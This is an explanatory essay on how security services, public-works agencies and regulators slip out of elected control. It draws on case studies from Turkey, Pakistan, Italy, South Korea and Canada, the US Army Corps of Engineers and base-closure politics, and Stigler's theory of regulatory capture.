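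On November 3, 1996, a car hit a truck near the town of Susurluk. The crash killed Hüseyin Kocadağ, a senior Istanbul police officer; Abdullah Çatlı, a far-right militant wanted by the police for murder; and Çatlı's girlfriend. Sedat Bucak, a member of parliament from a governing party, survived. His Kurdish clan supplied the state with paid militiamen. Çatlı was carrying official papers in a false name, including a weapons permit signed by Mehmet Ağar. Ağar, a former police chief who had become interior minister, resigned within days.

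An inspector working for the next prime minister reported in 1998 that officials had used criminals to kill people they suspected of helping Kurdish insurgents, and that some of these criminals also traded in heroin. The government withheld the most sensitive pages of his report. In 2001 a court gave six-year sentences to a police commander and a former intelligence officer. Ağar had parliamentary immunity for most of the following years. A court convicted him in 2011, and he served about a year.

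Susurluk proved that police, politicians and gangsters were working together, but not that one organisation directed them. Their best-documented crimes were part of a war that elected governments wanted to win. Tansu Çiller, who had been prime minister until earlier that year, said people who fired bullets for the state were honourable. Some elected politicians probably knew roughly what was happening and approved of it.

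Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's religious conservative party, which came to power in 2002, had good reason to fear Turkey's army. Officers had overthrown governments in 1960 and 1980 and forced others out in 1971 and 1997. In 2007 the police found grenades in an Istanbul house, and prosecutors claimed to have uncovered a secret network called Ergenekon that was planning a coup. In 2013 a court convicted most of the 275 defendants and sentenced İlker Başbuğ, a former head of the armed forces, to life in prison.

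The evidence was later discredited. In the parallel Sledgehammer case, prosecutors relied on computer files that officers had supposedly written in 2003, but forensic examiners found traces of Microsoft Office 2007 in them. A court acquitted the Sledgehammer defendants in 2015. An appeals court overturned the Ergenekon verdicts in 2016, and in 2019 a new trial court found no proof that the organisation had existed.

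Many of the police officers and prosecutors behind these cases had links to the religious movement of Fethullah Gülen, which was Erdoğan's ally until the two fell out in 2013. Erdoğan then accused Gülen's followers of running a "parallel state", a charge similar to the deep-state accusations they had used to remove their opponents. In July 2016 part of the army did attempt a coup, and his government then dismissed more than 100,000 public employees, most of them by decree and without a hearing.

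The charge that a "deep state" exists is easy to misuse because people who make it can treat a lack of evidence as proof that the conspirators hide well. The Susurluk scandal also made the Ergenekon accusations more believable, since Turks knew that something similar had existed. But the Susurluk accusations concerned named people and documents that others could check, while the Sledgehammer case failed once outsiders checked its documents. In the United States, politicians have since applied the phrase to the FBI, the CIA and much of the civil service, often to officials who had only followed a law or given unwelcome advice.

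### Pakistan: a service that answers to the army

Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI) formally answers to Pakistan's prime minister, but its director is nearly always a serving general whose career depends on the army chief. Civilians also helped bring the ISI into politics. Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto gave it a political cell in 1975, and in 1988 the agency helped assemble an alliance of parties against his daughter Benazir.

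Benazir Bhutto won that election anyway. In August 1990 President Ghulam Ishaq Khan dismissed her government. Before the new election in October, army chief Aslam Beg and ISI director Asad Durrani arranged secret payments to her opponents. A banker, Younis Habib, raised about 140 million rupees at their request. The rival alliance won 106 seats to her alliance's 44, although it received only about 113,000 more votes than hers out of nearly 16 million cast for the two.

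The margin was small enough that the money could have changed the result. But Bhutto had just lost office over corruption allegations, and a caretaker government of her opponents ran the country during the campaign. No one can separate the effect of the payments from that of her opponents' other advantages.

Asghar Khan, a retired air marshal, petitioned the Supreme Court in 1996. The court ruled on October 19, 2012, that the payments were unlawful and that the president had no authority to run an election cell. It also held that officers who gave unlawful orders or failed to prevent them were culpable. The court told the government to take action against Beg and Durrani and ordered an investigation of the politicians who took the money. It blamed the officers personally rather than the army or the ISI as institutions.

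Enforcement fell far short of the judgment. Durrani had named recipients in a sworn statement, and Habib had admitted his part in court. Even so, the federal police told the Supreme Court in 2018 that they lacked the evidence to continue and asked it to close the case. The court refused in January 2019. By then, more than 28 years after the election, prosecutors had still not brought anyone to trial over the payments.

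Pakistan's elected governments have also tried to take control of the ISI. In 1989 Benazir Bhutto put a retired general in charge of it, and the army bypassed him. In July 2008 a new civilian government announced that the ISI would report to the interior ministry, then withdrew the order within a day.

In December 2025 a Pakistani military court sentenced Faiz Hameed, who had led the ISI from 2019 to 2021, to 14 years in prison on charges that included political activity. The army was punishing an officer close to Imran Khan, a former prime minister who had become its opponent. A month earlier, parliament had amended the constitution to give the army chief lifelong immunity from prosecution. The army can therefore control the ISI when it wants to, but is itself mostly outside the control of elected governments.

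### Italy: reform under the wrong directors

General Giovanni de Lorenzo ran Italy's military intelligence service from 1955 to 1962, then took command of the Carabinieri, the country's military police. In the spring of 1964, while the Christian Democrats and the Socialists were negotiating a new coalition, he prepared Piano Solo at President Antonio Segni's request. The plan was for the Carabinieri alone to occupy public buildings and broadcasting stations and detain people on the left. De Lorenzo never carried it out, and the Socialists accepted a more cautious programme.

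Historians disagree about whether Piano Solo was a planned coup, an emergency plan or a way to frighten the Socialists. A threat that worked would have left the same record as a plan that nobody meant to use. Segni's involvement also makes it hard to call Piano Solo a simple revolt against elected authority, because parliament had elected him, even if it had not given him the power to do this.

De Lorenzo's old service had collected about 157,000 files, many of them on politicians, priests and business people with no connection to spying. After a magazine revealed the plan in 1967, governments used state secrecy to keep parts of the record from the public for more than 20 years. De Lorenzo lost his post as head of the army and then won a seat in parliament.

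In 1974 magistrates arrested Vito Miceli, another former head of military intelligence, on suspicion of conspiring against the state. A court later acquitted him, but in 1977 parliament replaced the service with a military agency, SISMI, and a civilian one, SISDE. The new law made the prime minister responsible for both and set up a parliamentary committee to oversee them.

Four years later, police searched premises belonging to Licio Gelli, a businessman who ran a secret Masonic lodge called Propaganda Due, or P2. They found a list of 962 names, including government ministers, generals and the heads of both new services. The government fell, and parliament banned the lodge in 1982. A parliamentary commission under Tina Anselmi accepted the list as genuine. Courts later convicted Gelli and two SISMI officers of planting false leads in the investigation of the 1980 Bologna railway station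 bombing, which killed 85 people.

Some people on the P2 list may have joined to advance their careers, so membership does not prove that everyone on it took part in a plot. But the 1977 reform depended on the loyalty of the new directors. Ministers had appointed them legally, and the new oversight committee had not discovered the lodge.

In 1993 Italians learned that SISDE officials had been stealing from the service's secret funds. Parliament replaced both agencies again in 2007. It also strengthened the oversight committee, required its chairman to come from the opposition, and limited how long governments could keep documents secret. State secrecy still made it hard for courts to hold officials accountable. In 2013 an appeals court convicted Niccolò Pollari, a former head of SISMI, over the CIA's kidnapping of an Egyptian cleric in Milan. The Constitutional Court then upheld the government's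 claim of state secrecy, and Italy's highest criminal court overturned the conviction. The European Court of Human Rights found in 2016 that Italy had used secrecy to let those responsible escape punishment.

No plot on the scale of the earlier ones has come to light since 2007. The law may be part of the reason, but the Cold War had already ended by then, and the fear of a communist government, which had motivated much of the plotting, had ended with it.

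### South Korea: services that worked for the president

Park Chung-hee created the Korean Central Intelligence Agency (KCIA) in 1961, after taking power in a coup. He used it against his opponents, and in 1973 its agents kidnapped one of them, Kim Dae-jung, from a hotel in Tokyo. The agency's director shot Park dead in 1979. According to The Korea Herald's *Defense Counterintelligence Command to be dissolved in reform drive*, Chun Doo-hwan then used his position as head of military security, a separate service, to seize control of the country.

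South Korea became a democracy in the late 1980s, and its presidents have since restricted the KCIA's successor, now the National Intelligence Service (NIS), several times. Chae's *Can Korea's NIS earn trust while taking on bigger threats?* lists a ban on political interference in 1999, a ban on routine visits to parties and newspapers in 2014, and the loss of domestic security intelligence in 2020. Kim Dae-jung, who had been a victim of the agency, introduced the 1999 ban as president, but investigators later confirmed that the NIS had illegally listened to politicians' phone calls during his administration.

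During South Korea's 2012 presidential election, Won Sei-hoon, director of the National Intelligence Service (NIS), had his staff post online comments supporting Park Geun-hye, the governing party's candidate, and opposing Moon Jae-in. Park won with 51.6 percent of the vote to Moon's 48. The courts took years to settle the case. In February 2015 the Seoul High Court sentenced Won to three years for neglecting his duty to stay politically neutral, according to DW's *South Korea jails former spy chief* (2015). That July, the Supreme Court ordered a new trial. The agency admitted trying to sway the election after Moon had become president, according to Snopes' *South Korean Agency Confirms Efforts to Sway 2012 Election* (2017).

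The Supreme Court upheld a four-year sentence for Won in 2018, with 11 of 13 justices agreeing that he had broken both the election law and the NIS law, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lesson from the ruling*. The Asia Business Daily's *'Political Manipulation' Won Se-hoon Sentenced to 7 Years in Appeal Trial* reports that an appeals court gave him seven more years in a separate case, on charges that included running teams of civilian commenters and misusing the agency's budget. Other NIS directors had passed secret funds to President Park's office. So the money freed the agency from parliament but tied it more closely to the president.

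Moon's government then took away the NIS's power to investigate suspected spies and gave it to the police. Parliament passed the change in 2020, and it took effect in 2024. The aim was to separate the people who collect intelligence from the people who can make arrests.

The next serious attack on elected government came mainly from outside the National Intelligence Service. On December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol, who had made his name as a prosecutor partly by investigating Won's election interference, declared martial law. The Defense Counterintelligence Command, the successor to Chun's old service, sent troops to the National Assembly and the election commission and organised teams to arrest politicians. The soldiers withdrew after the Assembly voted to end martial law.

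In September 2026 a court sentenced Yeo In-hyung, who had led the command, to 18 years in prison (The Korea Times, *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles*, 2026). He had written a memo listing 14 people to arrest. Another commander's troops had used no direct force at the Assembly, and the judges attributed this partly to citizens who resisted and to field officers and soldiers who carried out their orders half-heartedly (최, *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형*, 2026). Yoon received a life sentence for insurrection and appealed.

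The NIS did not lead the arrests, and its deputy director, Hong Jang-won, testified that he had ignored Yoon's order to help with them. That is some evidence that the reforms had worked. But NIS director Cho Tae-yong falsely claimed that Yoon had given no order to arrest politicians. In November 2026 the Supreme Court upheld his prison sentence of two and a half years, treating the lie as a breach of the ban on political activity, according to The Korea Times' *Supreme Court finalizes 2 1/2-year prison term for ex-spy chief* (2026). All three courts acquitted Cho of neglecting his duty by failing to report the arrest order promptly to the Assembly.

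The police, who had gained powers from the NIS, did worse. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Yoon's defense minister gets 30 years as others face prison* (2026) reports that the national police chief was sentenced to 12 years in prison and the Seoul police chief to 10 for using officers to block the Assembly. The police have since become more powerful. After parliament voted to remove prosecutors' remaining investigative powers, President Lee Jae Myung warned in August 2026 that the police would soon be the most powerful agency in government. The Korea Times' *Lee says police will be biggest power, stresses need for reform* (2026) reports that he wanted a new government body to reform them.

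Lee's government dissolved the Defense Counterintelligence Command that summer. The defence ministry had complained of its "excessive" powers, from collecting intelligence to investigating suspects, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Defense ministry to dismantle counterintelligence command involved in martial law bid* (2026). *Defense ministry launches new counterintelligence headquarters* (Bahk, 2026) reports that the ministry divided the work among three bodies. One does counterintelligence, another inspects military security, and the ministry's criminal investigators handle espionage cases. The plan also cut the staff from about 3,000 to 1,500, ended monitoring of political trends and required regular reports to the Assembly.

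This reform warrants caution. Moon's government had already dissolved the command's predecessor in 2018, renamed it and cut its staff by about 30 percent. Defence Minister Ahn Gyu-back argued that earlier reforms had failed because they reshuffled people without changing the structure. An officer quoted by The Korea Herald objected that the new arrangements put too much supervision under the defence minister. An official replied that the body checking for illegal acts would be independent. The officer's concern is serious because Yoon's defence minister planned the troop deployment and was sentenced to 30 years in prison for it.

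The NIS has also begun to gain duties again. A law passed in September 2026 added economic security and a wider role against cyberattacks. The Korea Times' *Expanded espionage law marks step in right direction* (2026) argues that years of political restructuring have weakened the country's intelligence agencies. The police and a new Serious Crimes Investigation Agency now investigate espionage, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *New espionage law requires stronger counterintelligence capabilities* calls for closer cooperation between them and the NIS. Public trust in the NIS has risen too, although Koreans can't see most of what it does. Chae cites a 2026 Gallup Korea survey that ranked it second of eight institutions, up from sixth in 2009.

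### Canada: a repair that mostly held

After separatists in Quebec kidnapped a British diplomat and murdered a provincial minister in October 1970, the federal government wanted better warning of such attacks. The Security Service of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, responded with a campaign of its own. Its officers burned down a barn to prevent a meeting, broke into a left-wing news agency, opened mail, and secretly copied the membership list of the Parti Québécois, a legal separatist party.

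An accident led to the exposure, as at Susurluk. In 1974 a bomb went off in the hands of Robert Samson, an RCMP officer who was planting it at a businessman's home. At his trial two years later, Samson said he had done worse things for the force and mentioned the news agency. The Parti Québécois soon won power in Quebec, and its government opened an inquiry in 1977. The federal government appointed its own under Judge David McDonald that July.

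Canada's McDonald Commission reported in 1981 that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) had long used illegal methods, and that these were not the work of a few officers. Ministers had not always known about them. In 1973 the minister responsible for the RCMP wrongly assured a member of parliament in writing that the force did not open mail, based on what the force had told him. The commission recommended taking security intelligence away from the police.

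Canada's Parliament created the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) in 1984. CSIS could not arrest anyone and needed a judge's warrant for its most intrusive methods. The law barred it from investigating lawful protest unless the protest was connected to a specific threat such as espionage or violence. An inspector general checked its work for the minister, and an outside review committee could examine nearly all its files.

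Many CSIS staff came straight from the old service, so the early years tested the new rules. In 1987 the review committee criticised the branch that watched suspected subversives, and the government closed it. The first director resigned the same year, after CSIS used false information to obtain a warrant. Outsiders found these failures within CSIS's first three years and forced changes.

Separation also caused problems. Poor cooperation between CSIS and the RCMP damaged the investigation of the 1985 Air India bombing, which killed 329 people, and CSIS erased many of its recordings of a main suspect. South Koreans who criticise the transfer of spy investigations to the police worry about similar problems.

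The repair was not permanent either. After 2001 the RCMP returned to national security work and gave American officials inaccurate information about Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer. The United States sent him to Syria, where interrogators tortured him. A public inquiry cleared him in 2006. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that CSIS had illegally kept data about people who posed no threat. These cases are serious, but in each one Canadians could establish what had happened through a court or an inquiry. Canada has been weaker at punishing those responsible, since prosecutors secured hardly any convictions for the crimes of the 1970s.

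### What the five cases have in common

| Country | Money | Files and leverage | Allies | Protection from the law | What elected governments did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | Secret state funds; drug profits | Shared involvement in crimes | Army, police, far-right gangsters | Parliamentary immunity; withheld evidence | Few convictions, then mass trials and purges |
| Pakistan | A banker's secret payments | Politicians who had taken the money | Army | Little enforcement by civilian authorities | Failed to take over the ISI |
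| Italy | Secret funds, some of them stolen | About 157,000 files | Carabinieri; P2 lodge | State secrecy | Replaced the services in 1977 and 2007 |
| South Korea | Secret funds, some passed to a president | Wiretaps; reports on political trends | Presidents; army | Presidents' backing | Jailed directors, moved powers, split up the military service |
| Canada | Police budget | Secret files; a stolen party list | No army or criminal partner | Prosecutors' reluctance | Created a civilian service under outside review |

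The clearest pattern in these cases is that a senior politician helped the agency. Segni asked for Piano Solo, a Pakistani president backed the payments, and Korean presidents used the services against their rivals. Leaders who have been involved in this way are badly placed to discipline an agency afterwards. Their successors have more reason to act, but they may want to use the agency themselves, as the wiretapping under Kim Dae-jung suggests.

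The army's political power probably explains most of the difference in how hard it was to restore elected control over these services. Pakistan's elected governments could not take over the ISI without confronting the army, which had removed several of them. Turkey had a similar problem until the 2010s. Canada's ministers faced no such danger, so they could close the Security Service by passing a law. South Korea lies in between. Its army had seized power before, but in 2024 many soldiers would not use force against the legislature.

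Secret money appears in four of the cases, but that does not establish that it makes a service harder to control. If nine in ten security services had secret budgets, five picked at random would all have them 59 percent of the time. Testing the link would require comparing these countries with others whose services had the same kind of money and stayed within the law.

Five countries chosen because of their scandals can't supply that comparison. They also can't show how often services become states within states, or which reform worked, because several things usually changed at once. Italy rewrote its law after the Cold War, and South Korea reformed its services while becoming a democracy. A weak government may also be both a cause and an effect of a strong service. The cases do show that replacing an agency is not enough. P2 members headed Italy's new services within a few years, and South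 Korea's renamed military service, six years after its reform, took part in an attempt to shut down the legislature.

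## How do client groups and congressional committees shield an agency from the president?

The US Army Corps of Engineers does military work and also builds dams, levees and harbours for civilians. Its officers answer to the president as commander in chief, so on paper he controls them more tightly than almost any other builders in government. Yet for much of the twentieth century, presidents had great trouble stopping the Corps from building projects they opposed. It kept its independence through the protection of members of Congress and the people who wanted the dams, not through force.

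Political scientists call this kind of alliance an iron triangle. The agency plans projects in particular districts. Congressional committees authorise and fund them. The client group, here farmers, barge companies, contractors and local businesses, gives committee members votes and campaign support and lobbies for the agency's budget.

A president who wants to cancel a dam has to deal with the agency, its client group and the congressional committee. He can leave the dam out of his budget, but the committee can put the money back, and to veto it he has to veto the whole bill that contains it. The client group gives members of Congress a reason to fight him, and he needs the same members' votes for the rest of his programme.

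The committees also gain from putting many projects in one bill. Suppose 100 districts pay equal taxes, and each wants a dam that costs $15 million but is worth only $10 million. If 51 districts combine their dams in one bill, each of them pays $7.65 million in taxes and gains $2.35 million. The other 49 pay the same and get nothing, and the country as a whole loses $255 million. A majority can therefore vote for 51 wasteful dams, while a president elected by all 100 districts has more reason to object.

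### The Kings River

In *Muddy Waters* (1951), the classic study of the Corps, the political scientist Arthur Maass described how local groups asked their representatives for a survey, the Corps carried it out, and the committees put the approved projects into large bills. A lobby called the National Rivers and Harbors Congress brought the parties together. Members of the U.S. Congress were honorary members of the lobby, and a sitting senator, John McClellan, was its president. Maass thought the Corps treated Congress as its real employer, though it didn't simply serve local interests and turned down many requests.

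His main case was a dam at Pine Flat on the Kings River in California. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers wanted to build it for flood control. The Bureau of Reclamation, an Interior Department agency that supplied water to western farms, wanted to build it for irrigation. The Bureau's study, *Kings River project in California* (1940), is dated January 23, and the Corps' study, *Kings River and Tulare Lake, Calif* (1940), is dated January 29.

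The choice of builder affected what farmers would pay. Reclamation law required them to repay the cost of irrigation. KVPR's *The Story of Pine Flat Dam* (2025) notes that the law also included a 160-acre limit, which threatened the valley's large landowners. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' oral history *Water Resources People and Issues*, one speaker recalls that the project would have been cheaper for local interests under the Corps. Another passage in the interviews says that water users preferred the Corps so that they wouldn't have to pay for the water.

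President Franklin Roosevelt wanted the Bureau of Reclamation to build Pine Flat Dam. He had already had to manage relations between the Army Corps of Engineers and his own planning board, which reviewed public works. A January 1940 memorandum published by the Shapell Manuscript Foundation suggests that the chief of engineers stated in writing that nobody in the Corps objected to the board's continuing. Congress abolished the board in 1943 and gave Pine Flat to the Corps in the Flood Control Act of 1944. Roosevelt signed the act, which also authorised many other projects.

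President Truman then told his budget director to impound the construction funds until the government had settled how farmers would repay their share (Truman Library, 1946). He said Roosevelt had repeatedly taken the same position on reclamation policy. The Corps still completed the dam in 1954.

Congress also targeted the officials who tried to enforce repayment. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers oral history describes a clause that barred paying a Reclamation commissioner or regional director who was not an engineer. The clause cut off the salaries of Commissioner Michael Strauss and his director in Sacramento, and the interviewee blamed a California senator who was furious about the Pine Flat charges. In 1976 a federal appeals court ruled that the acreage limit applied on the Kings River, but in 1982 Congress exempted most Corps-built dams from the limit.

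Maass's book is presented with an obvious bias, because Harold Ickes, who wrote the foreword, had run the Interior Department and lost the fight to the Corps. But Truman's statement independently confirms that two presidents wanted a different policy. The case also shows how an agency can gain autonomy when its principals disagree, since a majority in Congress defeated Roosevelt and the Corps didn't have to do it itself.

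### Carter's list

In February 1977, a month after taking office, President Jimmy Carter asked Congress to stop funding 19 of about 320 water projects under way. In *Water Resource Projects Message to the Congress*, Carter (1977) said the 19 could not be supported on economic, environmental or safety grounds and promised a review of the rest.

General Ernest Graves, who directed civil works for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, took part in the screening. In the Corps's *Engineer Memoirs*, he recalls that the first pass raised questions about 51 projects and that there was already "a din up in Congress" by then. Members objected that Congress had passed laws to build these projects and presidents had signed them. The list of 51 was never released.

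Carter announced the results of the review in April in *Water Resource Projects* (1977). Of the 32 projects he had reconsidered, he wanted to cancel 18, modify five and leave nine alone. Reclamation and the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power and development corporation, also had projects on the list.

| | February 1977 | April 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects to lose their funding | 19 (11 Corps, 8 Reclamation) | 18 (12 Corps, 5 Reclamation, 1 TVA) |
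| Saving on those projects in the 1978 budget | $289 million | $177 million |
| Total saving on those projects | $5.1 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Further saving from modified projects | None proposed | $1.5 billion |

The largest of the nine projects that Carter left alone, the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, still needed $1.1 billion. One project under review would have benefited only two companies, Carter said, and another would have cost more than $1 million for each landowner it helped.

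He also complained that the government still judged old projects by the low interest rates in force when Congress had authorised them. The choice of rate could decide whether a project passed its economic test. Suppose a dam costs $100 million and brings benefits of $5 million a year for 50 years. At 3.25 percent interest, those benefits are worth about $123 million today, which is more than the dam costs. At 6.5 percent, they are worth only about $74 million.

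Carter had less room than Truman to withhold money, because a 1974 law restricted impoundment. When his administration deferred $12.6 million of spending on water projects, Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) investigated (GAO, *Deferrals of Budget Authority for Water Resources Projects*, 1977). On April 27 the House voted 252 to 143 against an amendment to cut $100 million from the water budget, according to *Water Projects* (1977) by the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental campaign group. Carter also needed the support of Senator Russell Long, whose committee handled taxes, but two of the 18 projects Carter wanted to cancel were in Long's state of Louisiana.

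That summer Carter accepted a compromise that dropped about half of the 18 projects for the year. Graves says in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Ernest Graves* that most of the projects in trouble went ahead and only a few "fell by the way". Although he had spent his career in the Corps and thought Carter had misjudged Congress, the compromise broadly supports his account.

Carter did better with his veto. In 1978 Congress passed a public works bill with money to start construction on 53 projects. The bill also required the Corps and Reclamation to hire 2,300 more people and abolished the council Carter used to review projects, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Water Projects III* (1978). Carter vetoed it, and the House voted 223 to 190 to override the veto, well short of two-thirds. Congress then passed a version closer to what he wanted.

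The veto was more useful against new projects than old ones, because new projects could not begin until Congress passed legislation. In January 1980 the House voted 263 to 117 against deleting projects in seven states from another bill, according to Voteview's database of congressional votes (*96th Congress > House > Vote 680*, 1980). The House passed the bill, but it never became law.

### Making local beneficiaries pay

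By the early 1980s, Congress had authorised far more water projects than it was funding. GAO's *Water Project Construction Backlog* counted 934 authorised Corps and Reclamation projects at the start of fiscal year 1982, needing about $60 billion to complete. Congress funded 289 of them that year. The other 645, which needed about $24.5 billion, got no construction money.

President Reagan's officials insisted that he would not approve new projects unless local beneficiaries paid more. After ten years without a major authorisation law, many of the Corps's allies preferred a smaller subsidy to none. The Water Resources Development Act of 1986 required local partners in harbour projects to pay 10 to 50 percent of the cost during construction, with a higher share for deeper harbours. Local partners in most flood control works had to pay at least 25 percent. The act authorised about $16 billion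 of work, of which the federal government was to pay about $12 billion. It also cancelled nearly 300 old projects.

Under cost sharing, if each district in the example of 51 dams has to pay a quarter of the cost of its own dam, its gain from the bill falls from $2.35 million to about $0.5 million. At 35 percent, which Congress made the minimum for flood control in 1996, each district loses about $0.2 million, so the representatives have no reason to form a majority. Real districts differ, and many projects were still worthwhile for the people who got them. But a local government that has to raise its own money has a reason to ask whether it needs the dam.

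The law reduced the subsidy, but the alliance survived. Congress passed similar acts roughly every two years until 2000, according to the Congressional Research Service (2018). In 2007 Congress overrode President George W. Bush's veto of another, worth about $23 billion, by 361 to 54 in the House and 79 to 14 in the Senate.

### Autonomy from many supporters

The Post Office and the Department of Agriculture, Carpenter's examples of agency autonomy, relied instead on their reputations and on support from varied groups to resist politicians, so no single client could tell them what to do.

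The Post Office began experimenting with free mail delivery to farms in 1896 and had about 32,000 rural routes by 1905. Farmers, newspapers and mail-order companies liked the routes, and moral reformers valued the department's campaigns against obscene mail. Postal officials used this support to push for savings accounts at post offices and a parcel service. Congress approved the savings accounts in 1910 and the parcel service in 1912, despite opposition from bankers, private express companies and country shopkeepers.

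Seaman Knapp of the Department of Agriculture ran demonstrations on working farms to show southern farmers how to grow cotton despite the boll weevil, a beetle that was destroying their crops. Local merchants and bankers helped, and from 1906 a Rockefeller charity paid for part of the work. In 1914 Congress made farm demonstrations a permanent national programme.

Officials in these departments thought of the programmes first and then gathered support for them, so they did more than carry out a standing bargain. The Corps, by contrast, usually worked from requests that local groups had already made through Congress. It had great power to resist presidents but seems to have had much less freedom to choose its own goals.

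The two patterns can turn into each other. The county agents who continued Knapp's work helped organise local farm bureaus, which joined to form the American Farm Bureau Federation. The federation became one of the strongest lobbies in Washington, and by mid-century critics were describing farm policy as an iron triangle.

### Issue networks

In 1978 the political scientist Hugh Heclo called the idea of iron triangles "disastrously incomplete". Government had taken on far more work, and each policy now attracted lawyers, economists, activists, congressional aides and former officials. He called these loose groups issue networks. People entered and left them easily, and had knowledge of a subject in common but often disagreed about it. A president in such a system could find allies more easily, but he might struggle to find anyone who could make a deal and keep it.

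Later research mostly supports Heclo's view of how open policymaking had become. For *The Hollow Core* (1993), John Heinz and three colleagues drew on interviews with nearly 800 lobbyists who worked on agriculture, energy, health and labour. They found that lobbyists dealt mainly with their own allies and that no central group could broker agreements across any one of these fields.

The Corps also had to deal with new participants. A 1969 law required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects, which gave opponents grounds to sue. Daniel Mazmanian and Jeanne Nienaber concluded in *Can Organizations Change?* (1979) that the Corps had responded seriously to the environmental movement and consulted the public more. The advocacy group Environmental Defense reported in *Desire for Army Corps Reform Stalls Water Projects Bill* (2002) that members of both parties had forced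 their leaders to delay a bill because they wanted outside experts to review large projects. The 2007 act required such reviews.

But the same act authorised billions of dollars of new work over a president's objections. More people took part in water policy than in Maass's day, which made the alliance harder to maintain, but it could still win. *The Hollow Core* is limited evidence about public works because it studies who talks to whom, which can't settle who gets the money.

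### A rule that closed bases

A similar alliance supported military bases. The armed services ran them, congressional committees funded them, and nearby towns depended on the jobs. In 1977 Congress required the Pentagon to give notice and complete detailed studies before closing a large base, and the Pentagon closed no major bases for the next decade.

In 1988 Congress let a commission appointed by the secretary of defence draw up a list of military bases to close. Under the procedure Congress adopted in 1990, the Pentagon proposes a list, an independent commission holds hearings and revises it, and the president has to accept or reject the whole list. If he accepts it, the closures go ahead unless Congress passes a resolution against them within 45 days, and members can't amend that resolution to save one base.

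Under ordinary rules, members of Congress with threatened bases could trade votes to protect them all, and the bases stayed open if Congress did nothing. Under the new procedure, the closures went ahead unless Congress rejected the whole list. A member whose district lost a base had to persuade a majority to reject every closure, although most members had lost nothing. Opponents would usually need two-thirds of both chambers, since a president who had approved the list could veto the resolution.

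The House refused to block the base-closure lists by votes of 381 to 43 in 1989, 364 to 60 in 1991, 343 to 75 in 1995 and 324 to 85 in 2005. The Senate refused by 83 to 12 in 1993. The first four rounds closed 97 major bases. The end of the Cold War made closures easier, but Congress had created the first commission and accepted its list before the Berlin Wall fell.

This rule also kept the president from punishing one opponent's district, as he could have with an ordinary power to close bases. When President Clinton tried in 1995 to keep jobs at two bases in California and Texas by handing the work to private contractors, many members of Congress thought he was favouring states he needed in the next election. The procedure works only if Congress first agrees to limit itself, and Congress didn't approve another round until December 2001. That round took place in 2005, and Congress has since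 refused several Pentagon requests for a further one.

### Is this escape from elected control?

For the most part, the Corps escaped the president's control but not Congress's. The committee members who protected it were elected too, like Hoover's admirers in Congress. The full House also supported the projects and rejected cuts to them by large margins in 1977 and 1980. Under the Constitution, Congress decides what to spend, so an agency that builds what Congress votes for is obeying one of its principals.

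Voters still may not have gotten what they wanted. A bill can win a majority even if nearly every project in it would fail on its own, and a taxpayer in Ohio has little reason to keep track of a dam project in California. This is a failure of representation in Congress, and giving the president more power over the Corps would correct it only if he chose projects on their merits.

An agency is more responsible for the outcome when it misleads the members of Congress who vote on its projects. In 2000 Donald Sweeney, a Corps economist, reported that his superiors had removed him from a study of larger locks on the upper Mississippi after he found that the locks weren't worth building yet. That December the Army's inspector general concluded that Corps officials had manipulated the study to justify construction. If Congress had relied on those figures, the Corps would have chosen the project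 for it. But the manipulation was public by the time Congress authorised the locks, in the 2007 act it passed over Bush's veto.

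## Do industries come to control the agencies that regulate them?

Unlike the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds things for its clients, a regulator is supposed to restrain companies, for example by limiting their prices or making them prove that a product is safe. If the companies end up directing the regulator, it can do the opposite of what the legislature created it to do. Critics call this regulatory capture and have blamed it for financial crises, oil spills and mine explosions. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) complain that many of these charges rest on a plausible story and little evidence.

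### The life cycle of a commission

The political scientist Marver Bernstein gave the classic account in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). He thought commissions change as they age. A reform campaign creates a commission, which at first fights the industry with enthusiasm. Then the public and Congress lose interest, but the commission still has to deal with the industry every day. It starts to value good relations, and eventually it mainly protects the companies it regulates. Bernstein thought legal independence made this worse because it cut commissions off from the president's support.

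Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, raised several objections to Bernstein's theory. Railroads had supported the 1887 law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because price discrimination was undermining their cartels, and later amendments seem to have been less favourable to them. The theory also can't predict whom an agency will favour when it regulates rival industries, such as railroads and trucking, or explain why an industry strong enough to take over an agency couldn't have stopped Congress from creating it. Weingast (1978) compared the theory with the budgets Congress gave to several agencies, and his tentative results ruled it out.

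### Stigler's market for regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit from the start. He listed four things a government can offer an industry: cash, limits on new competitors, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices. Established companies usually prefer limits on competitors to cash, because a subsidy would attract new companies to share it. His example was the quota on imported oil, which cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry.

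As with wasteful dams, each voter loses too little from any one policy to make studying it worthwhile. The industry has a lot at stake and can offer a political party votes and money. A politician who refuses favours to ten large industries will make a well-funded opponent of each.

Stigler tested the idea on state limits on truck weights in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-distance freight from railroads. He expected higher limits where farms owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where the railroads' average haul was longer, since trucks competed less over long distances. Across 48 states, these three factors explained half the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks. By his figures, an extra 100 miles of average rail haul was associated with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher. For six-wheel trucks, the factors explained only a quarter of the variation, and road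 quality had no statistically significant effect. The clearest sign of the railroads' influence came from Texas and Louisiana, which limited trucks to 7,000 pounds of cargo if they served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one.

He also checked whether states licensed an occupation earlier if it had more members or if more of them lived in large cities. All nine statistically significant results went the way he expected, but more than half of his results weren't significant, and he called them "not robust". When he pooled the occupations, whether members lived in large cities mattered, but how many members there were didn't.

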